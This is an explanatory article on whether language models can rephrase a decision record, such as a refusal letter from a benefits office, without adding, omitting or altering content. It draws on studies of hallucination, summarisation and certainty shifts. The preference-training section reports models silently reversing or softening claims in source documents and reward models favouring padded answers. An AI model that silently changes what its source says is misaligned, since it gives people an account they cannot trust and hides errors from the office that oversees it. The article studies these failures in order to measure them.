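# Can a language model be confined to rephrasing without adding content?

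## What rephrasing without adding content would mean

Language models are programs that generate text, trained on very large collections of writing. In many systems, another component works out a result, such as a diagnosis, a refusal or a total, and the language model only formats, paraphrases, translates, simplifies or summarises it. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) says it is increasingly common for a solver or rules engine to compute the answer and for a language model to then write the explanation. This design depends on the model leaving the result unchanged, and testing whether it does requires a definition of "unchanged".

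Take an invented benefits office. Its benefit goes only to people who earn at least a set minimum. A set of rules decides each claim and a model writes the letter. Offices have a reason to want help with the letters: applicants for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, told the researchers behind *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) of struggling to decipher the bureaucratic language in theirs. For one claimant the rules produce this record:

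| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Outcome | refused |
| Reason | income below the minimum |
| Income | 1,450 |
| Minimum | 1,600 |
| Status | provisional |
| Review | possible within 30 days |

The record is the source, meaning the text or data that the model has to rephrase, decision included. The rephrasing step is the part of the system where the model may change the wording, format or language of the source but not its content. Here is a letter that stays within that limit:

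> We have refused your claim because your income, 1,450, is below the minimum of 1,600. This decision is provisional. A review is possible within 30 days.

The wording is stiff because more natural phrasing would add content that the record lacks. "Your monthly income" would add a period that isn't in the record. "You have 30 days from the date of this letter to ask for a review" would read better, but it is unclear from the record when the 30 days begin, or whether they limit the request or the review itself.

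An addition is a claim in the output that the source does not support:

> We have refused your claim because your income, 1,450, is below the minimum of 1,600. Once your income reaches 1,600, we will pay the benefit. This decision is provisional. A review is possible within 30 days.

An omission is a claim in the source that the output should have kept and did not. Every sentence of this letter is correct, and the claimant never learns of the review:

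> We have refused your claim because your income, 1,450, is below the minimum of 1,600. This decision is provisional.

An alteration is a source claim that survives in changed form, with a different number, scope, cause or degree of certainty:

> We have refused your claim because your income, 1,450, is below the minimum of 1,600. This decision is provisional. We will review it within 30 days.

A certainty shift is a change that makes a claim sound more or less certain than it does in the source. For example, if a rephrasing turns a possible review into a promised one, the claimant may wait for a review that nobody has scheduled.

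Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted errors in simplified text along the same lines, as insertions, deletions and substitutions, and graded each by whether the main idea survived. Very small changes can alter the meaning. One sentence in their data allows people to add cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omits those four words, so it seems to allow the same thing for the unmodified version, which the original implicitly forbids. Omitting "provisional" from the benefit letter would change its meaning in a similar way.

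The categories also overlap. When simplifying a medical text, a model changed a finding of no difference in operating time between treatments to a statement that there was too little evidence to determine whether there was an important difference. Devaraj and colleagues present this as an insertion, but it is a certainty shift by the definitions above.

### Faithful and true

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Suppose the payroll data behind the record are wrong and the claimant really earns 1,650. The letter that gives 1,450 is still faithful, even though the figure is false. Changing it to 1,650 would correct the income but make the letter unfaithful, and the letter would then explain a refusal for low income with a figure above the minimum.

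Researchers usually call unsupported or contradictory output hallucination. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided it into an intrinsic kind, which misrepresents material from the source, and an extrinsic kind, which brings in material that the source lacks. Roughly, these are alterations and additions. One of their examples is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election. A model's summary gave it as 2016, which is right. (The same summary renamed the candidate Zac Goldwin.)

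Maynez and colleagues accepted additions like the year if they were factual and improved the summary, and reported that their field had no consensus on the matter. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) is similarly lenient. Its set notation counts only false facts as errors of truthfulness, so a true addition that stays on topic is not counted as an error. This seems reasonable for a news digest, but it does not suit the benefit letter, because the model has no authority to make its own statements about the claim and the claimant cannot tell which sentences came from the rules.

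### Entailment in one direction and in both

To say exactly when a source supports a claim, researchers use entailment, the relation in which one text must be true if another is true. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, give an everyday version and a logical one. In the everyday version a text T entails a text H if a person who reads and trusts T would infer that H is most likely true. For the logical version, write the meanings of the two texts as formulas φ_T and φ_H, and let B be the background knowledge that all users of the language share. Then T entails H when

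(φ_T ∧ B) ⊨ φ_H

that is, when φ_H holds in every situation in which both φ_T and B hold. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails that the Mona Lisa is his work, given a rule in B that whatever a person paints is that person's work. The converse does not follow from that rule, because people also produce works by composing or writing.

The two versions give different results for a decision letter. Someone who trusts the record would probably infer that an applicant with an income of 1,600 would get the benefit, so the everyday version allows the letter to add this. The logical version does not, because nothing in the record rules out a second obstacle.

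A refusal can have more than one reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home fit to live in. Either fact alone bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, was given the rules and the application but explained the refusal by the assets alone. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but a family that reduces its assets and reapplies will be refused again because of the home. In the paper's encoding of the SNAP rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that lead to refusal involve two or more separate reasons, though this counts possible cases, not real applicants. If the record lists both reasons and the letter gives only one, the letter contains an omission. But a letter can also mislead the claimant by faithfully rephrasing a record that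 lists only one reason, and then the record itself has to be corrected.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning whose words and structures can differ. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis express sameness of meaning as entailment in both directions. The source must entail the output, so that nothing is added, and the output must entail the source, so that nothing is omitted. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, apply this to sentences generated from data, where a correct text mentions all the input facts and only those. Their example input lists Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area. The output "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area" fails in both directions because it omits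 that Blue Spice is a pub and adds that you can bring children.

Dušek and Kasner restrict the two-way test to tasks in which the system does not select among the facts, which excludes summarizing. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis quote a sentence in which Mother Catherine, 82, the mother superior, will attend the hearing on Friday, and a human editor's shorter version in which she "will attend". The short version follows from the long one, but the hearing and the day cannot be recovered from it. For a summary, then, the source must entail the output, but the output need not entail the source. This requirement is very weak, since even an empty summary would meet it, so a summary also needs a rule on what it must keep. For the benefit letter, the office might require the outcome, the reason and the review.

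### The strict requirement

Together, these points give a strict requirement for the rephrasing step. Let R be the record, O the output, and L the ordinary meanings of words plus any glossary the office has approved.

1. Every claim in O follows from R and L.
2. A reader who has only O and L can fill in the fields of the record and get R back.

For a summary, the keep list replaces R in the second condition.

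Both conditions are necessary. A reader of the letter that promises payment at 1,600 could still fill in all six fields correctly, so only the first condition catches that addition. The letter that omits the review passes the first condition but fails the second, because the reader would have to leave a field blank. The second condition also catches the alteration, because a reader of "We will review it within 30 days" would enter the review as certain where the record has it as possible. Checking only whether the output entails the source would miss this change, since a claim that the review will happen entails that it is possible.

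### Where the requirement is unclear

Much of the difficulty is in deciding which knowledge belongs in L, as part of knowing the language, and which counts as outside facts. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests of faithfulness for leaving this boundary undefined. An article in their data reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf follower would read that as a paraphrase, but it would be new information to anyone else. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate category called Out-Dependent, in which the document D does not entail the sentence s, but D together with external world knowledge E does (D ⊭ s and E ∪ D ⊨ s). A sentence is fabricated if it does not contradict D but D and E together still do not support it.

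Trained readers disagree even about single rewritten sentences. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers judged whether rewrites of scientific claims kept the original meaning. The most lenient found a change of meaning in 4.7% of their judgements and the strictest in 32.7%.

Translating a sentence can require adding information to it. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that languages differ in what information a speaker must include. To put "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator has to know whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed. The English sentence specifies neither. French requires a choice of formality, so "Where are you?" becomes either "Où êtes-vous?" or "Où es-tu?". *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation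 Set Production* (2023) uses this example, and a single sentence often doesn't give enough context to choose between them. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) describes the general problem as having to make implicit information explicit. Both models in *ConGA* (2026) defaulted to masculine forms when the source didn't specify a person's gender.

Jakobson mentions that a translator can avoid this by stating the uncertainty. In a language that distinguishes two from many, "She has brothers" could become "She has either two or more than two brothers", which is accurate but too awkward for a letter. Translation can also break the second condition, because the Russian sentence about the worker doesn't show whether the English had "a worker" or "the worker". Unless an office that writes to claimants in French adds gender and form of address to the record, or fixes one convention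 for everybody, the model will choose them.

Simplifying a text without adding content is difficult when a term needs explaining. Claimants may not know what "provisional" means. "This means that we may still change the decision" arguably just unpacks the word. "This means that we are waiting for more documents from you" adds content, though it might well be true in that office. Devaraj and colleagues accept that inserted text can usefully define jargon. *PlainQAFact* (2025), which covers plain-language summaries of biomedical research, treats definitions, background and examples as a separate kind of content and checks them against outside references because the source does not contain them. This tests whether the added text is true, while the strict requirement is that it be faithful to the source. A definition of "provisional" can meet both standards if the office writes it and makes it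 part of L.

Rephrasing can also change the tone. A reader would recover the same record from "Your income is below the minimum" and "You failed to earn the minimum", but only the second sounds like an accusation. In three studies reported in *How much for a transitive?*, the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Boroditsky had people read about accidents and judge how much blame and how large a bill the person involved deserved. In one pair of texts from this line of work, Mrs. Smith either "toppled the candle" or reached for a napkin as "the candle toppled". Readers blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, when she was the subject of "toppled". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* notes that a writer can make this switch without substantially changing the propositional content. The effect may depend on the language, since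 the one direct replication listed in FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, from 2022, succeeded in English and gave mixed results in Croatian. The strict requirement covers claims, so it does not prevent this kind of blame unless the office also fixes the wording of sensitive sentences.

### How much judgement each task needs

"Rephrasing" covers jobs that differ a good deal in what they leave to the model.

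| Task | What the model has to judge | What the output must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Almost nothing: layout, order, number style | The same values, recoverable exactly |
| Paraphrase | Which words are close enough in meaning | Entailment in both directions |
| Translation | The same, plus whatever the target grammar demands | Both directions, apart from forced choices |
| Simplification | Which terms to explain, how, and which details to drop | Both directions for the core claims, plus a rule for explanations |
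| Summary | What matters | Entailment from source to output, plus a keep list |

Even for formatting, someone has to decide what counts as the same. Gupta's checker, which compared number strings exactly, rejected 2400.0 where the data had 2400.00. Paraphrase is harder because near-synonyms are seldom full equivalents; Jakobson's example is that every celibate is a bachelor but not every bachelor is a celibate. Dušek and Kasner found system output that described a price range of "less than £20" as "cheap" and a restaurant marked as not family-friendly as "adult-only". Translation ranks above paraphrase in this ordering because grammar forces choices on the translator, and below simplification because each of those choices usually has only a few options, whereas the ways to explain a word are endless.

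Real assignments combine several kinds of rephrasing. An office that asks for "a short, friendly letter in plain French" is requesting a translation, a simplification and a summary at once, and leaving the exact tone to the model. The office can make many of these decisions beforehand by providing a list of what to keep, a glossary and a field for the form of address. That leaves the model less to decide, but measurement is still needed to check whether it stays within those instructions, and limits on its output are needed to enforce them.

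## Why language models add content: theory and mechanism

A caseworker can decide what a letter has to say and then look for the words. A language model settles both in one calculation. It produces text token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

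p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole letter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Predicting the next token is therefore mathematically equivalent to assigning probabilities to complete texts, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

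Suppose the benefit letter so far reads "A review is", and the model gives "possible" a probability of 0.90, "available" 0.07 and "scheduled" 0.02 (the figures are invented). "Available" changes the wording, while "scheduled" tells the claimant that the office has arranged a review. The calculation lists both words as possible continuations without marking which changes style and which changes content. Settings that vary the wording therefore vary the content too. Doubling the temperature, which halves every score before the softmax, cuts the odds of "possible" over "scheduled" from 45 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Models that reason before answering can draft and check first, but the draft, the check and the final letter all come from the same kind of distribution.

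An instruction to add nothing becomes part of the text from which the model computes its scores. It might lower the probability of "scheduled" from 0.02 to 0.00002, but it can't lower it to zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Kalai and Vempala make the more general point that a model that gives every string some probability must hallucinate with some probability, though perhaps very rarely. Even if only one letter in 10,000 contains an addition, an office that sends 50,000 letters a year should expect about five such letters a year.

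Many systems don't sample from the full distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and other settings exclude unlikely ones. These methods set some probabilities to zero, but they select by likelihood, and an addition may be the most likely continuation. Benefit letters usually discuss monthly income, so "your monthly income" could easily be more probable than "your income" even though the record gives no period. Greedy decoding would then add "monthly" in every such letter. Guaranteeing that no letter contains an addition requires restricting the possible outputs to faithful ones beforehand, which is the purpose of templates and some forms of constrained decoding.

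### How far the impossibility theorems reach

A non-zero probability can still be negligible. Several theorems have stronger conclusions, but whether they apply to a letter writer depends on their assumptions.

Kalai and Vempala prove a lower bound on the rate of hallucination. They consider a model trained on n documents, each with at most one fact and none with an error. The facts are arbitrary, in the sense that no rule would let anyone work out a missing one; their example is a sentence about what a named woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. The model receives no prompt. If it is calibrated, the pieces of information that it generates with probability z also turn up, on average, in a fraction z of real text. Under a further assumption, that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

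hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. F is the number of facts, and H is the number of possible false statements of the same kind. M is a proxy for what the model has not seen, since a collection in which many facts appear only once has probably missed many others. If half of the lunch reports appear once, a calibrated model invents about half of the lunches it reports. *Innovation* (2026) notes that even in this setting, without an added assumption about the probabilities of the facts, the bound becomes vacuous when the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

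The claimant's income of 1,450 in the benefit letter is an arbitrary fact that no training corpus contains, but it is in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it. Kalai and Vempala call errors against a supplied source closed-domain hallucinations. They see "no clear statistical argument" that these must occur, because anyone who can check a text against its source can discard any text that contains errors. That is right, but the difficulty then lies in doing the check.

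Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the analysis to prompts, so their theorem does formally cover rewriting. They use the model as a judge: any response to which it gives more than a threshold probability counts as valid. They then ask how often this judge errs on an even mixture of valid responses and random wrong ones, and prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

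where V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, E the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration. When the prompt asks for an obscure person's birthday, the judge can do little better than chance, and the bound is high. When the prompt contains the record, telling 1,450 from 1,540 takes only a comparison. The judging error can then be close to zero, in which case the theorem requires no errors at all.

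It doesn't rule them out either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the question contained everything needed to answer correctly. They attribute this to a model poorly suited to the task, because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. A reasoning version that spelled the word out got it right. Their other example is a very old kind of model that uses only the previous two words. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model can't distinguish which should continue with "her mind" and which with "his mind", and it errs at least half the time. Errors in rewriting are also failures to use information in the source, and better models can reduce them. Kalai and colleagues reject the view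 that all language models must hallucinate, since a program that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never does.

The best-known claim of inevitability comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat the truth as a function f that gives one correct output for each input, and count any departure from f as hallucination. In their proof, they list the models h_0, h_1, h_2, ... beside the inputs s_0, s_1, s_2, ... and define the correct answer to s_i as something different from the output of h_i, so every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong. A variant of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

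The function f in this proof is constructed only to make the models fail. An office's task, by contrast, has an error-free computable function, because a short program that inserts the record's six fields into fixed sentences produces a faithful letter for every valid record. Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem about all computable models does not apply when a model gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples, and they do not account for errors on problems that a model is computationally able to solve. Rephrasing a short record seems to fall under both exclusions.

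One of the hard problems they list, entailment in first-order logic, does bear on rephrasing. It is undecidable, which means no program can determine for every pair of formulas whether one follows from the other. This rules out a perfect checker for the strict requirement if the texts can be arbitrarily complex, but comparing six fields with four sentences is a much simpler task.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result of Xu and colleagues but dispute its practical meaning. A model can fail on infinitely many inputs even when the chance of meeting one of them is as small as anyone wants. They prove that suitable training can make the chance that small, given enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, it is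 caused by the data or the algorithm. Their proof shows only that such training is possible, so an office cannot use it to work out how much data is enough or whether any model on sale has had it. Since the theory does not settle how often a model adds content, that rate has to be measured.

### When prior knowledge replaces the source

One possible cause is that a model's general knowledge competes with the text in front of it. *When Less is More* (2026), by researchers at Baidu, Tsinghua University and two other universities, tested this with systems that compress text. One language model, the compressor, turns a passage into a short series of numerical vectors, and a second, the decoder, has to reproduce the passage word for word from the vectors alone. The researchers trained nine compressors from the Qwen3 and LLaMA 3.2 families, with 0.6 to 90 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers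 in a model). They trained each at three compression rates (4, 16 or 64 tokens of text per vector), for 27 set-ups in total. The decoder was always the same 8-billion-parameter model.

They measured the result in three ways. BLEU scores the overlap of word sequences between the original and the reconstruction. To test replaced facts, they used passages that contradict common knowledge, for example by stating that Einstein was born in France, and counted how often the reconstruction still supported the passage's answer. They also tested whether the reconstruction preserved relations, such as who did what to whom and which noun a qualifier belongs to. In one example, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" became "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny". The table gives the scores for a mid-sized compressor and the largest one in each family. Higher scores are better.

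| Compression | Compressor | BLEU | Replaced facts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 4× | Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 4× | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 4× | LLaMA 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 16× | Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 16× | Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 16× | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 16× | LLaMA 3.2 90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
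| 64× | Qwen3 4B | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 64× | Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 64× | LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 64× | LLaMA 3.2 90B | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

At 4× compression, the Qwen3 compressor with 32 billion parameters reproduces more of the wording than the one with 4 billion but loses more of the facts and relations. Changing a single word hardly affects BLEU, even when that word is essential to the meaning. The four smaller Qwen3 compressors all score 0.83 or 0.84 on replaced facts at 4×, and the score drops only at 32 billion parameters. In the LLaMA family, the drop comes between 3 and 11 billion. At 64×, the smallest compressors also do badly.

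The researchers varied the set-up to see whether the effect would go away. Among compressors trained on scientific abstracts, the one with 8 billion parameters still scored below the one with 4 billion on every fidelity test. Qwen3 32B still fell short of the 4B compressor when given a decoder of its own size. The researchers also changed the balance between the two parts of the training objective, but they tabulated results only for the 0.6B and 4B compressors, which did not have the problem. The losses also made the reconstructed passages less useful for answering questions. When another model answered multi-step questions from them, its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) was 24.1 with the smallest Qwen3 compressor and 14.6 with the largest, against 33.3 with the original text.

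The researchers propose an explanation based on the next-token distribution. With vectors from larger compressors, the decoder spread its probability over more alternatives at each step, and a wider spread correlated with lower scores on relations. The larger compressors' vectors also varied in more independent directions, which correlated with more replaced facts. Most of this evidence is correlational, but in one intervention, removing the weakest of those directions improved fidelity, as long as the researchers did not remove too many.

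These results don't give an error rate for paraphrasing. The compressors produced vectors rather than prompted paraphrases, and the decoder never saw the source. Compression discards information by design, so the decoder had to fill the gaps. Because the target was exact reconstruction, training penalized even a perfect paraphrase. In the benefits office, the whole record stays in the prompt while the model writes. The results still matter for measurement, because they show that a text can look closer to its source and be less faithful to it. They also give a reason not to assume that a larger model will keep unusual facts more reliably.

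### What training rewards

Models also add content because their training text does. Maynez and colleagues documented this in 2020 with a collection of BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence served as its reference summary. Journalists had written these sentences as introductions, often with details missing from the rest of the article. Of 500 reference summaries, 76.9% contained material that the rest of the article did not support, as did 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from four models trained on the collection. This is to be expected, since training rewards a model for matching the reference word by word, including its additions.

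The journalists' reference summaries explain the alterations less well. They misrepresented material from the article in 7.4% of cases, while the models did so in 16.9% to 19.9%, so the models had weaknesses they did not learn from the journalists. These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because a current chat model writes summaries on request and its manner comes mostly from later stages of training.

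In one of those stages, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers that score well. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took answers to about 100 questions for each of five features, such as length or jargon, and wrote versions that exaggerated the feature. Reward models and models acting as judges preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases and the version with lists in 89.5%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The training data was part of the cause. Where only one of two answers used a list, the human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

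Padding usually adds content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The wordier version also mentions a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. If the short answer were a source text, both details would be additions. But the study used open questions with no source text, so it is only an inference that the same preferences make models embellish a decision letter.

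Tests that reward guessing may have a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives at most partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. The equivalent in a letter would be supplying a start date for the 30 days when the record has none, though Kalai and colleagues didn't measure rewriting either.

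Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, come closer to the question because they asked models to summarise documents included in full in the prompt. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in the central claim, which agrees with what models generally treat as true in one version and conflicts with it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. They measured the gap, in percentage points, between the rates of faithful summaries for the two versions.

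The gap grew during training. For Tulu-3 70B, an open model with published intermediate versions, it rose from 4.2 points after training on example answers to 31.2 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It rose from 6.3 to 26.1 points for Tulu-3 8B and from 5.0 to 11.3 for OLMo-3 7B. The kind of error also changed. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the share of summaries in which Tulu-3 70B reversed the claim without noting the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

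Model size made a difference here too, with a gap of 7.2 points for Llama-3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap on the plain summarising prompt, at 32.3 points. However, that figure counts refusals as unfaithful, and an office would notice a refusal but could send out a reversed claim without noticing. On the sensitive documents, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases.

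Preference training has this effect, but the reason is less clear. Zahraei and colleagues tested whether the reward model used for Tulu 3 favours answers that override the source. It mostly scored the faithful summary higher, in 97.4% of pairs on matters of opinion and 78.6% on sensitive ones, though a second way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result. The advantage for faithful summaries was smaller where the models were least faithful, but still present. When the researchers repeated the training without its safety data, faithfulness to sensitive documents improved by 7.5 points after preference optimisation. But the overall gap only fell from 21.8 to 20.2, because the models became slightly less faithful to documents with false facts or wrong mathematics.

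Most decision records contain nothing that conflicts with a model's beliefs, and on matters of opinion, where models have no firm beliefs, the gap was close to zero. But records do contain mistakes. If a record wrongly gave an income of 1,650 as below the minimum of 1,600, a model might correct the reason without flagging the change, and the office would lose its chance to notice that the refusal was wrong. With real posts of health misinformation, the models usually failed by softening the claims, which is a certainty shift, and hardly ever reversed them.

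Adding an instruction to stay faithful raised the rate of faithful summaries by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models, but lowered it for five of them. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B, one of the five, had often reported a claim correctly and then added a disclaimer. The instruction banned any added opinion or judgement, which ruled out disclaimers as well as corrections.

Developers can also change what the training rewards. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes a way to build preference pairs from source documents alone, by scoring summaries with several automatic measures of faithfulness and discarding pairs on which the measures disagree too much. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt their own pairs so that the faithful summary was always preferred, and reran only the preference stage. The gap fell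 from 21.6 points to 10.7.

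## Experiments on a single rewrite

The most direct way to find out how often a model changes content is to give it a text, ask for one rewrite and compare the two. The comparison is the hard part. Researchers can ask a judge whether the meaning changed, measure a distance between the texts, look for grammatical markers or, if the text is a program, run both versions. The rates they report depend heavily on the method and on how large a change must be to count.

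### Shifts in certainty

A hedge such as "may" is easy to lose in a paraphrase, and the result still reads well without it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then a rewrite shifts it by

δ = c(output) − c(source)

and their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

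Belem and colleagues couldn't observe c directly, and existing classifiers that score one text at a time gave scores near the maximum even to texts that differed in confidence. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. So Belem and colleagues showed both texts to a model, GPT-5.4 mini, without revealing which was the original, and asked which presented its main finding more confidently. The possible answers ranged from clearly one text to clearly the other, with "no clear difference" in the middle. They asked twice, once in each order, and counted a pair as unchanged if the two answers favored different texts.

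The sources were 397 single-sentence research findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which the researchers chose because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the research findings in the style of a New York Times journalist and the radiology sentences in simpler language. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that raised or lowered certainty, and the number of rises for every fall.

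| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
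| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, Gemini paraphrased a
statement that happiness "may be" strongest when parents first have a child as saying that it "is" strongest then. Llama was the exception on radiology, where it weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

Some imbalance is to be expected, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of the least and the most certain sources. On the science tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Shortening also explains part of the effect, since hedges are easy to cut. But among news rewrites within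 one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of cases.

The news task, whose prompt encourages a change of register, produced the highest rates. In one source, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku's version began "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". The same judge also found a shift in 23.9% of human-written news sentences about these findings, but the comparison with the models is rough because the journalists had other information and other aims.

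Radiology sentences shifted less than scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may have seen general scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar phrasing, whereas they have no prior information about a particular patient. The prompts also differed, because only the science prompt told the model to avoid copying phrases from the source. That instruction pushes the model to replace "may" along with everything else. An office that wants its letters to keep the word "provisional" should probably not ask the model to reword everything.

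The researchers also tested whether models strengthen claims they already accept, and found no meaningful correlation between a model's stated belief in a finding and the direction of the shift. Zahraei and colleagues did find that prior beliefs matter, but they used documents that contradict what models generally treat as true, rather than ordinary research findings.

Most of the five models were small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from the same families. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 shifted 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did no better than the nano version. On radiology paraphrases, Opus (27.4%) was hardly better than Haiku (29.1%), while GPT-5.4 (19.0%) improved on nano (25.8%). The mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, 11.1%. It was also the judge and might have favoured its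 own style, although a separate classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order. Size helps in some cases but doesn't remove the problem. All these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may do better.

Rates were lower for whole documents. When the models rewrote 500 research abstracts, 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that the judge could match shifted, with 3 to 11 times as many rises as falls. In 800 sets of X-ray findings, the figure was 2.0% to 5.0%. Belem and colleagues did not validate this version of the judge against human readers, but the low rates for the X-ray findings are plausible because most sentences in them are plain descriptions with no hedge to remove.

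### How far to trust the judge

For the single sentences, Belem and colleagues checked the judge against people. They had 129 annotators compare pairs from a set of 240 on the same five-point scale. The annotators agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical annotator's had 0.34. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's answer at least as well as one of these annotators does, but a single annotator predicts the others poorly.

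This matters more for slight shifts than for obvious ones. The researchers tested an early version of the judge on 100 sentences they had deliberately weakened and 100 they had strengthened. It detected 99 of the weakened sentences and 91 of the strengthened ones. But on 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it still reported 13 shifts, nine of them increases in certainty. A rate of 12.5%, like that for GPT-5.4 nano's simplified radiology sentences, might therefore reflect few real shifts. False alarms at the level seen in this test could not produce a rate of 64%, but a full paraphrase changes more than these light edits did, so the judge might make more errors on it.

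Many of the reported shifts are also small. One listed rise in certainty is from "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate". Counting only pairs in which one text is *clearly* more certain lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%. Rises still outnumber falls for four of the five models. An older classifier, which is poor at detecting rises, found shifts in 24.7–36.0% of science paraphrases and 6.0–13.0% of radiology paraphrases.

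So the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The right threshold depends on the text. "You can have a review" is only slightly more certain than "A review is possible", but a claimant could reasonably read the first as an entitlement.

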